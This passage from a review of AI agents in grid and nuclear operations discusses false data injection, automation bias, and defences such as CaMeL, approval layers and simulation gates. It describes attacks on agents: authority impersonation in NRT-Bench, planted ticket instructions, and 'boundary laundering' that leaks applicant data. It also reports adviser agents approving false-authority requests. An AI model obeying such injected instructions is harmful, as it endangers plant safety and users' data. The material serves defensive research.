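This is exactly the same as before, so a test based on the mismatch cannot detect the attack.

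In the example of two parallel lines feeding a town, each line carries 60 megawatts and the town uses 120. If an attacker changes one line's reading to 48, the lines appear to deliver only 108 megawatts, and the test may flag the difference. If the attacker changes both line readings to 48 and the town's to 96, the readings match and there is no difference to flag. An N-1 study using those readings then finds that if one line failed, the other could carry the whole load within its 100-megawatt limit, when it would actually have to carry 120.

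The attacker needs to know the network and control enough meters. Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, shows that someone with this knowledge could also manipulate readings to change electricity prices for profit. Much of the early research used the simplified equations above, while real estimators usually use more accurate, nonlinear ones. The review *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) covers work showing that nonlinear estimators are vulnerable too. One defence is to protect a set of meters chosen so that the attacker cannot change every reading needed to make the false picture consistent.

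An agent that reads the estimator's output would receive the false figures with a good quality score attached.

### How people respond to advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with a reliable but imperfect aid made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to report, and errors of commission, following wrong recommendations that accurate instruments contradicted. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

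FirstEnergy's staff made something close to an error of omission when they trusted the absence of alarms over phone calls from AEP. A false work order is more likely to lead to an error of commission, because the approver sees a recommendation to act.

Similar effects appear with language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half received only correct advice and scored about 85%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored about 73%. No group worked without advice, so some of this gap may reflect the loss of helpful advice in those three cases rather than harm from the errors. Still, the experiment shows that training and a medical degree did not fully protect the doctors from wrong recommendations.

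Control-room staff differ from both groups. They work in teams, know their grid well and often have other instruments, but they may have less time. The experiments therefore give reason to be cautious about relying on human approval, but they can't be used to estimate how often approval would fail at a utility.

A large volume of requests makes careful approval harder. If one person must approve 160 drafts in an eight-hour shift, they have at most three minutes per draft. Checking a line rating against an engineering drawing could take longer. Hospitals have had a related problem with automatic warnings about prescriptions. In a review, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of them. Many overrides were justified, but people who often see unhelpful warnings can learn to dismiss useful ones too.

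People can also miss an alert that takes work to interpret. In 2003, MISO received alarms showing that breakers had opened in FirstEnergy's area, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. A draft that says "no limit violations" creates similar work if the approver has to look up the rating behind it. The assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built requires a single-use approval token for certain actions, but the token does not show whether the person checked the reasons for the action.

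### Language models in a simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when language models make the decisions themselves. Five agents run a simulated nuclear plant. One commands the team, two control the reactor and turbine sides, one does minor field work, and one is a safety adviser. In each run, all five use the same model.

An attacker can send the team messages as an outsider, a supposed manager or maintenance worker, a supplier, or a compromised auxiliary agent. Each session allows up to ten messages, and the attacker receives a summary of each message's effect after sending it. For example, an attacker posing as a plant manager might ask for routine information, build trust, and then demand an urgent change to a safety system.

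The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and temperature, and uses them to assess six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat from the core. An attack counts as successful only if the plant loses one of these functions, and no language model judges the outcome. A fixed set of rules sorts proposed actions by risk and always blocks some of them, such as disabling a safety system. Other high-impact actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a person.

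The main experiment tested two models in 574 sessions each, and the attacker wrote new messages for each model. GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. Pretending to have authority was the most effective strategy, succeeding 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attempts to extract and exploit the agents' hidden instructions succeeded only 9.0% and 10.6% of the time, respectively.

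Lee and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded attacks, without changing the messages, against four models:

| Model | Sessions that ended with a lost safety function |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% |

These lower rates don't measure the risk from a determined attacker, who would react to the team's answers. Lee and colleagues also filtered the recorded sessions before the replay. Claude did worse than GPT in the main experiment but better in the replay by only four sessions, so the benchmark doesn't clearly rank the two.

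Fifty of the 149 attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have nearly separate weaknesses, but if the four had failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 attacks would have defeated at least one and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. This is good evidence against a large shared weakness, but it doesn't show that the models' weaknesses complement one another. Each model also faced each recorded attack only once, so the same model might have failed on different attacks in a second run.

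They calculate that requiring unanimous approval from a panel of all four models for every action would have blocked all 50 attacks. They call this an upper bound because a real attacker could adapt to the panel. This rule could also delay or block an action the plant urgently needs.

The effect of safeguards in the main experiment depended on the model. Lee and colleagues compared runs with and without ten optional guardrails, such as limits on who may order an action and a requirement to cite a procedure. They also varied whether the team had a safety adviser.

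| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No optional guardrails, all conditions | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| All ten guardrails, all conditions | 20.2% | 38.5% |
| Normal plant, guardrails, no adviser | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Normal plant, guardrails and adviser | 1.4% | 43.1% |

Each figure in the last two rows comes from 72 sessions. With GPT, the adviser cut successful attacks from 15 to 1, which is unlikely to be chance. With Claude, successful attacks rose from 24 to 31, which could easily be chance. The data support the claim that a safeguard can work well with one model and fail to help another, but they are weak evidence that it makes the second model less safe. Lee and colleagues found in the records that the Claude adviser often approved requests from people falsely claiming authority, while the GPT adviser rejected them.

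For real plants, the benchmark can show that separate roles and a reviewing agent do not necessarily stop a persistent deceiver. It can also identify combinations of models and safeguards that need more testing. It can't be used to estimate the probability of a reactor accident, because the simulator uses simplified rules instead of a detailed model of reactor physics. It also doesn't test human judgement, because a program approves the actions, and the agents control the plant directly instead of advising staff. Tests on a full training simulator with licensed staff would give better evidence about a real control room.

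### How a local loss spreads

When bad advice puts equipment out of service, the size of the loss depends on what else relies on that equipment. In a 2010 paper, Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and its communications. A power station needs a communications node to control it, and that node needs electricity. When some nodes fail, their partners in the other network fail too. This can cut off more nodes, which then bring down their own partners.

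The networks in the model can collapse suddenly. If the links are random and each node has four on average, a single network keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two networks that depend fully on each other lose theirs when about 39% of the nodes in one have failed.

In a real grid, however, when a line trips, its power redistributes over all the remaining paths according to their electrical properties, so the next overload may be far away or may not happen at all. Korkali and colleagues (2017) compared the abstract model with models that included power flows and control. In most of the cases they studied, connecting the grid more closely to its communications made the grid less vulnerable, because the connection also allowed staff or software to respond to trouble.

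According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the disturbance in the 2003 cascade weakened with distance, and areas with dense or higher-voltage networks absorbed it better. Most of New England separated from the failing grid and kept its supply and demand in balance.

The abstract model is still useful for finding mutual dependencies. If a grid operator's agents run in a data centre powered by that grid, a blackout could shut them down just as staff need advice on restoring power. Backup electricity would help only if the network connection to the control room also kept working.

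### Protection that does not depend on the agents

A false recommendation does not switch off the devices that protect equipment, and this is the best reason for reassurance. A relay measures current and voltage locally and can open a breaker without input from a language model. Interlocks work the same way, and staff can use manual procedures if the advice becomes unavailable. Most mistakes by an advisory system should therefore result in a rejected draft, an unnecessary cost or a limited outage, but only if several conditions are met.

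The agents must have no way to change the protection, even indirectly. An agent without access to the relays might still prepare the settings file that an engineer loads into them. The settings must also come from independent data. If an engineer sets the overload protection for the neighbouring line from M, the relay will use the same false rating of 125 as G and C.

Protecting each piece of equipment does not necessarily keep the lights on. Many relays on transmission lines calculate impedance as

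$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

where V is the voltage and I the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls sharply and the relay opens the breaker. But a heavy overload on a weak grid has a similar effect. If the voltage drops by 10% and the current rises by 50%, Z falls to 60% of its normal value. In 2003, the Sammis-Star relay responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit. Other relays then did the same across Ohio and Michigan, and the Task Force found that this made the cascade faster and wider. Automatic disconnection of some customers can contain such an emergency, but FirstEnergy had no such scheme in place.

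Manual procedures require staff who know when to use them and have practised doing so. FirstEnergy had written procedures for severe overloads but did not follow them that afternoon, because its staff did not recognise the emergency in time. They had learned mainly on the job, without simulator training for emergencies. An operator that relies on agents for routine studies would need to have its staff regularly run and judge studies themselves.

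Finally, protective devices respond only to conditions they can measure. The trees that caused outages on three major lines had been growing for years, but the relays could act only once the trees touched the wires. An agent that wrongly marks a stretch of line as trimmed could cause an outage many months later, and until then every relay and interlock on the line would work normally.

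## Safeguards outside the model and how well they work

A relay can act only after wrong advice has reached the equipment. Operators can stop many errors earlier with safeguards in the ordinary software around the agents, such as the code that holds credentials, passes messages and runs tools. These safeguards apply the same rules no matter how strongly a text influences the model. Each blocks only some of the routes an error can take, and most make the system slower or less useful.

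### Limits on access, messages and steps

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task needs. In the outage example, R can read the whole case file S, although it needs only P's conclusion and the crew's contact details. If the operator removes this access and has P send the contact details, the routes from D to R fall from eight to four, and all four go through P. If D also stops writing to S and reports only to P, one route remains. However, G and C then see D's background notes only if P passes them on.

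Separate read and write tools make these limits easier to set. If one tool both searches and edits the outage calendar, any agent that needs to look up a date can also change it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing agents into roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, and preventing them from changing their own privileges. If an attacker plants an instruction in a ticket, the Reader that processes it can't change anything, so the attack also has to work on a second agent. Legitimate requests need the same handoff, which takes time.

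The Directorate also recommends replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. This closes the route used by the Drift attacker, whose stolen tokens kept working until someone revoked them. The new credentials can still be misused during the job, and a long grid study may fail halfway if its credential expires too soon.

In a structured handoff, agents pass each other a form with fixed fields instead of free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. With a form, those two fields would be empty, which would make the booking agent stop and ask.

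P's handoff to R could be a form with fields for the line, the hours, whether a generator must run, and the source of each entry. Software could reject a form with an empty generator field, and a yes-or-no field can't hold a planted instruction. But the software would accept an incorrect "no", and designers tend to add a remarks field, which allows free text again.

A step limit stops agents from sending one another tasks indefinitely, though it may also cut off a legitimate study that needs more steps.

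Network segmentation puts systems in separate zones and restricts traffic between them. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, an attacker who has compromised a customer-support agent moves on to the billing and refund agents because nothing separates them. A stricter form of segmentation is a data diode, a hardware link that can send data in only one direction. An operator could use one to copy readings from OT to the office network where the agents run. No agent could then send a command back through that link, whatever its permissions. The agents also couldn't request a fresh reading, so they might work from an old copy. The link doesn't check whether the readings are true, and people can still carry out a bad work order on the equipment.

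Because such limits don't depend on the model's judgement, researchers can test them by assuming the model has already failed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, so only the surrounding infrastructure can stop it. The paper reports that its delegation limits reduced performance by 8.6 percentage points in interactive tasks.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

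Adaptive testing has shown that filters for hostile text often fail once an attacker rewrites the text, even if they stop known attacks. Filters can also block useful work. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards against two fixed attacks on AgentDojo tasks. A guard based on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of its 64 legitimate tasks during those attacks, compared with 42 without a guard. Another guard let two attacks through but had little effect on ordinary tasks. The agent completed 22 of 32 with that guard and 23 without it.

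CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is designed to protect an agent without having to recognise attacks. It uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program for the whole task before the system opens any documents. The quarantined model reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check every tool call against a security policy.

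For an outage request, the program might read the ticket, have the quarantined model extract the line number and hours, run the N-1 study, and draft a work order if the line passes. If the ticket also contains an instruction to email the network database to the contractor, that instruction has no effect because the program has no such step. The ticket can still supply a wrong line number or a false claim about the generator, and it can affect which of the program's existing branches runs. The privileged model still reads tool descriptions, so CaMeL does not protect against a supplier that hides instructions in one.

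Researchers disagree about how much useful work this design costs. Schroeder de Witt describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Two later tests found a much larger cost:

- *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 but did not stop every attack.
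- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks switched on. The paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many.

Both comparisons come from designers of rival systems, who may have been better at configuring their own. But the second paper also gives a convincing reason for the loss, which is that some tasks require what a strict policy forbids. For example, a planner may need to send a confirmation to the address in a contractor's ticket, while the policy bars using untrusted text to determine a recipient. The paper proposes letting designers endorse particular uses of untrusted data, which recovers some of these tasks but weakens security for them.

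*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how CaMeL affects task completion in a multi-agent system, in which a coordinator and four specialists worked on 112 professional tasks. The research team included one of CaMeL's designers, so it had no obvious reason to make the design look bad. Giving every agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off the policy checks, which could have reduced completion further if left on. They also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any results.

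The same paper shows that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. In one test, a database agent retrieved information about job applicants, a coordinator summarised it, and a notification agent sent the summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. Text planted in the database had no effect on the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator included its summary in its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

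Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents if one tool returns untrusted text and agents can use tool results in their messages. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The first is an instruction, which the interpreter rejects if it depends on any tool's output. The second is a set of named values that the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model never reads.

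On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Compared with CaMeL on each agent, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so this benchmark can't show how much multi-CaMeL would help the strongest models against a more determined attacker.

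Tracking where data came from can also reduce how many approvals staff must give, because an action that depends only on trusted data may not need one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that such tracking cut requests for human approval by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of completed tasks. With the same reduction, the approver with 160 drafts in a shift would have about 62 to 107 to review, with roughly 4.5 to 8 minutes for each instead of three. The experiment assumed that people stop every harmful action they review, so it didn't measure how accurate their reviews are.

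### The Greek transmission-grid assistant

Mylonas and colleagues published unusually detailed tests of a protective layer for a grid assistant in September 2026. Their assistant answers questions about a model of the Greek transmission grid with 35 buses and 46 lines, using historical measurements. The language model can only request a tool or give a final answer. Ordinary code checks each request and answer against four rules:

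1. Only tools on an approved list may run.
2. No request may use more than a set number of steps, normally five.
3. No tool with side effects may run until a person approves it.
4. Every number in the results must come from the simulator, the database or the checked inputs.

The approval in the third rule applies to one tool with one exact set of inputs, so nobody can reuse it for a different line. It expires after five minutes by default. Someone who spends six minutes checking a rating against an engineering drawing would have to start again.

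To enforce the fourth rule, the layer gives each computed value a label such as F1. The model writes the label in its answer, and the layer replaces the label with the number. If the model writes its own number, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary. This happened for 4 of 331 answers in the main test. When a simulation finds no solution, the layer reports the result as unavailable. This would prevent the false reassurance of a report listing zero violations.

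The benchmark has 118 tasks, including routine questions, simulations, malformed requests, missing data, failed services and 14 attacks. The main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, is small enough for a utility to run on its own hardware. In 590 runs, five for each task, it chose the right tool in 96.5% of applicable cases and succeeded at 93.7% of tasks. The four rules held in every run, although the model requested a tool not on the list 15 times.

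Mylonas and colleagues then ran every task three times on each of four models. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, and the rules again held in all 1,416 runs. When a rule holds in all of n independent runs, the lower 95% confidence bound on how often it holds is

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

or about 99.8% for 1,416 runs. This applies only to the benchmark, where many runs repeat the same task. An attacker would look for cases outside it.

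Switching off one protection at a time gives better evidence that the layer was responsible, because the model and the tasks stayed the same.

| Protection removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Checks on the format of requests | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through |
| List of approved tools | All 9 requests for unlisted tools went through, but failed because those tools did not exist |
| Approval | All 45 runs that required approval went ahead without it |
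| Step limit | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, and one made 14 tool calls |
| The whole layer | All 45 runs went ahead without approval, and 61% of answers contained unsupported numbers |

The layer also made the assistant more useful. On ordinary tasks, the same model succeeded 92.5% of the time with the layer and 47.3% without it, although it chose tools almost equally well in both cases. Most of the difference came from unsupported numbers, which the scoring counted as failures. The language model took nearly two seconds per request, and the checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to make a decision.

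The rules do not guarantee that an approved action is the right one. In three runs, the request named two lines, but the model proposed an action on only one. The approval rule still held because it covers only whether someone approved the proposal. In another 11 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs, for example by retrieving a generation forecast when the question was about demand. Those answers contained only genuine numbers and named their sources, so a careful reader could have noticed the mistake.

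The rules also do not guarantee that the input data are correct. The layer flags missing and implausible values, but it would let through the false line rating of 125 megawatts and correctly name the database as its source.

The 45 unapproved actions also couldn't have operated a breaker, because the tools that needed approval only ran a line-outage simulation and two kinds of forecast. The results are strong evidence that code can enforce an approval step, but they don't show how well staff would use it, because a test program gave the approvals. Mylonas and colleagues next plan a control-room simulation to compare work with the assistant against work with the dashboard alone.

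### Simulating an action before allowing it

TwinGridShield, which Rafy described in August 2026, checks the likely physical result of an action instead of asking for approval. An agent can propose to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the demand at a bus, or do nothing. The gate applies the proposal to a simulated copy of the grid and calculates the new power flows. It releases the action only if the command is well formed and

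$$\hat{f}(x,a) \in S$$

where x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed action, $\hat{f}$ is the simulator's prediction, and S is the set of states that meet all the programmed limits. In these states, the grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and the agent has not disconnected too much demand. If the prediction falls outside S, the gate blocks the action, lists the violated limits, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

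In the example of two parallel lines, the gate would block a proposal to open either line, whether it came from an attack or a mistake, because opening one would overload the other.

Rafy tested the gate on a public 14-bus grid in 1,000 random operating conditions, half of them under attack. A program proposed actions at random and was set to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time under attack, so the results don't measure how easily an attacker could mislead a language model. The gate stopped all 421 unsafe actions in the attacked half and refused no safe ones. A text filter let 210 of the same actions through. The gate's median delay was 0.18 milliseconds, though a national grid would take longer to simulate.

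The perfect score mainly shows that the code works as intended, because the experiment used the same grid model to label actions as unsafe and to block them. In a second experiment, the true grid differed from the gate's model. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate approved.

| Difference between the model and the true grid | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each bus differs randomly, up to this amount | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
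| Every line's true rating is lower by this amount | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Random errors in demand partly cancel out, but lower ratings all shift the result in the dangerous direction. The last column includes cases like the false rating in database M, since 100 is 20% below 125. Like the gates in Xia's experiment, this gate depends on the records it checks against.

The gate refused no safe actions in these tests either. The rating errors could not have caused such refusals, because any flow within a line's true rating is also within the higher recorded one. Records that understate ratings could cause false refusals, but Rafy didn't test them. A safety margin would reduce false approvals but also block some safe actions.

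The simulation covers one action at a time and leaves out voltage limits and the N-1 study, so a maintenance outage could pass even if the remaining grid could not survive the loss of another line. To catch this, the operator would need a gate that runs the full N-1 study, which takes longer.

When a safeguard rejects a proposed action, someone still has to find a safe alternative. Rojas and colleagues let an agent revise its proposal a limited number of times, and the system reports failure if no version passes. Their agent for diagnosing contingencies reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3%, but it repaired only 17 of 39 problem cases, so an engineer would still have to deal with the other 22.

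### Detecting errors and recovering from them

Some errors will get past every preventive safeguard. Operators then have to notice them, undo what they can, and keep the service running meanwhile.

| Measure | Speed | What it can miss | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Little delay for agents, but investigations can be slow | Errors that nobody looks for | Staff time to search large records |
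| Anomaly checks | A short delay at each handoff | Wrong values that look normal | False alarms interrupt good work |
| Rollback | Depends on how soon someone finds the error | Effects outside the computer system | Valid work since the last good copy may be lost |
| Switching agents off | Fast if the design allows it | Orders that staff have already carried out | Staff must do the work another way |

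Investigators can explain a failure only if the logs include what each agent received and how it interpreted it, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, they may find D's note about the generator but not learn that D took the claim from a ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping agents where they can't write to the logs, which would have stopped the update agent in the agency's earlier scenario from deleting the firewall logs.

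TwinGridShield also makes changes to its log detectable. Each new record $r_t$ gets a code

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

where H is a function that turns any input into a short code, and $h_{t-1}$ is the code of the previous record. If someone alters an old record, its code and all later ones no longer match. The operator needs to keep a trusted copy of a later code elsewhere, or an intruder could recalculate the whole chain. The method protects the history of decisions but doesn't show whether they were right.

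Anomaly checks can stop an error before the next agent uses it. Reid and colleagues suggest either fixed rules, such as an allowed range for each value, or a separate model that flags implausible results. A range check would accept the false rating of 125. A rule that flags every rating changed since the previous study might catch it, but staff would also have to review every legitimate change.

The reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues propose putting known errors into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest capping each reviewer's workload and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds the cap. This slows the system at busy times, but without it reviewers may approve requests they haven't had time to consider.

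Rollback restores a saved copy from before the error. It works well for the case file S or an outage calendar if the operator knows when the error began. If D wrote a false note on Monday, restoring Tuesday's copy brings the note back. Rollback also can't recall a crew that has received a work order, or reconnect customers after a line has tripped. The operator has to contact everyone who acted on the bad information.

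Switching agents off is harder than stopping one program, because an agent may have started others. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to every agent it started, and that agents have time limits so that any agent that misses the signal eventually stops. Withdrawing the agents' credentials would add protection if any kept running.

The service can continue without the language model if staff can still use the simulators, databases and displays directly. The Directorate recommends designs that keep some functions working when others fail, and the Greek experiment gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. Mylonas and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that chose tools by fixed rules. It completed 77.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for the full system, and failed every task that required several steps. Staff could also get the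 same results from the normal dashboard, in five to eight actions instead of one typed request. Losing the language model would therefore slow staff down but not stop their work, as long as the operator had kept the dashboard and enough people who knew how to use it.

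## Official advice, legal duties and the dispute over adoption

A utility that can fall back on its ordinary dashboards still has to decide how much work to give agents. Security agencies have published voluntary advice on this, and some utilities also have binding legal duties. For a tool that only advises staff, the voluntary advice is in some ways stricter than the law.

### What the security agencies advise

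In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners recommended that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also advised organisations to consider simpler solutions before using agents for a repetitive job, including dropping the job if it has little value.

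The agencies want organisations to start with clearly defined tasks, widen access in stages, and reduce it after failures. The system's designers or the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

Drafting a work order might count as low-risk because a person can reject the draft, but the "non-sensitive" condition is harder to meet. In the December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners say that network diagrams and asset inventories need particular protection because they stay valuable to attackers for years. Agent G in the outage example can't run a grid study without similar data. Read literally, the May guidance would rule out the outage example, and probably any assistant that works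 on a real grid model.

But the same guidance describes controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. Restricting agents to such work makes most sense as a default that operators should depart from only with good reason.

The December principles cover machine learning in general. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They accept AI that gives staff recommendations, so they distinguish between making a decision and informing one. In practice, R could end up making the decision if the person who approves its drafts never checks them.

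| Subject | Advice in the December principles | What it could mean in the outage example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Send data out of the OT network instead of giving AI standing access to it | G and C read a copy of the grid data on the office network |
| Human responsibility | People remain responsible for physical safety, and recommendations go through the existing process for approving changes | R's draft gets the same review as an engineer's |
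| Fallback | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI methods, and keep staff able to work manually | Engineers run the studies themselves if the agents' error rate passes a limit |
| Suppliers | Require them to disclose AI features and to report signs that the AI can give improper advice | The contract covers D, G and any outside tools |

CISA and its partners also give a fictional business case in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. A utility that set similar targets for agents could tell whether they justified their cost.

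### Whether the EU AI Act covers an adviser

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Those systems include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force six days before that date. The new start date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

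McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, explains that high-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A utility that adds an agent or replaces a model in 2028 may therefore have to decide whether the change is significant.

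Under the draft guidelines, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

- Its intended use is as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity.
- It is for managing or operating one of the listed services.
- The organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience.

The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. Systems that only inform, support or optimise are not high-risk.

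The European Commission gives the example of AI that predicts outages and warns a grid control centre. It considers this system not high-risk because staff decide how to respond, the warning is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage. It reaches the same conclusion about supervised forecasts of grid imbalances, although it accepts that errors could affect grid stability.

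However, McCann FitzGerald lists an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to monitor critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. Such a system may also do no more than inform staff, so the boundary is hard to apply.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also applies to false warnings, but not to missed ones. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's staff lost time because they did not receive alarms. A warning system is one of several precautions as long as staff keep using the others.

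The outage assistant would probably fall outside the category, because it drafts work orders and has no control over the relays that protect equipment. It would be harder to exclude if the utility stopped running its own N-1 studies and relied on G's instead. Picault and Goubet cite the Act as a reason for human oversight of grid studies, but on the Commission's reading that legal duty may not apply to a planning assistant like theirs, though the engineering reasons for oversight would remain.

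A provider whose system matches a listed use can still claim an exemption, for example if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the provider must document its reasoning before releasing the system and register it in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects equipment does more than a preparatory task.

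The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the guidelines take into account the July amendment's change to the definition of a safety component.

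### NIS2 and the NERC CIP standards

By contrast, NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies to organisations according to their sector and size. It generally covers medium-sized and large companies in energy, transport, drinking water and other essential sectors, and has no separate category for AI. A covered utility that uses agents in its operations must manage their security risks, whether the agents control equipment or only give advice.

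The required measures include access control, supply-chain security, incident handling and plans for keeping the service running. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. A utility that had not logged what each agent read would struggle to explain a leak from database M by these deadlines.

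EU countries had to put NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and several were late, so the details vary by country. They may also change. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a broader proposal, which includes cybersecurity rules, was still in the legislative process in July 2026.

In North America, the NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid. They apply mainly to BES (bulk electric system) Cyber Systems. The basic test is whether a device's loss, degradation or misuse would harm equipment needed for reliable grid operation, and would do so within 15 minutes of the device being needed or going wrong. Companies then rate each system as high, medium or low impact, largely according to the control room, power station or substation it serves. Systems at the largest control centres are rated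 high.

Under this test, a company can't discount a system because it has a backup. But the European Commission's draft exempts the outage-warning system partly because other precautions exist.

The outage assistant would probably fail the 15-minute test, because people approve its work orders days in advance. An agent that summarised live alarms for control-room staff would be much closer to meeting it. A computer that would fail the test on its own still has to meet many of the same requirements if it runs agents inside the protected network of a high- or medium-impact system. These include controlled remote access, regular reviews of software patches, and authorisation of changes. The standards are written around devices, so it is less clear how they apply to a language model in a supplier's cloud.

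| Rules | What decides whether they apply | The outage assistant | An agent that summarises live alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The system's safety function and the operator's designation | Probably outside | Unclear under the draft guidelines |
| NIS2 | The organisation's sector and size | Covered at most large utilities | Covered at most large utilities |
| NERC CIP | Possible harm to the grid within 15 minutes, or location in a protected network | Probably outside if kept on the office network | Possibly covered |

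### The case for keeping agents out for now

The May guidance is the official statement closest to this position, although the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not propose a ban. They argue that agents can behave in ways their designers did not expect, and that existing security evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. In their view, these problems make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

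The strongest argument for waiting is that adopting too early could do more harm than adopting late. A utility that delays for two years loses some engineering time but can adopt a better-tested system later. A wrong switching decision can cut off customers, and nobody can undo that. Staff who stop doing studies themselves may also lose the skills they need when the agents fail, a risk that CISA and its partners call skill erosion.

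This argument is stronger for live operations, where staff have minutes to check advice, than for planning, where they may have days. Waiting also has drawbacks, which the guidance does not estimate.

### The case for supervised advisers

Picault and Goubet want agents to "assist, not replace" experts. They argue that renewable generation and the growing number of scenarios require more simulations than engineers can prepare and interpret by hand. Experienced staff also have less time to teach newcomers, and an assistant that knows the software and standard study procedures could help train them. Mylonas and colleagues, who built the Greek assistant, similarly let a language model choose tools while ordinary code limits what the model can do.

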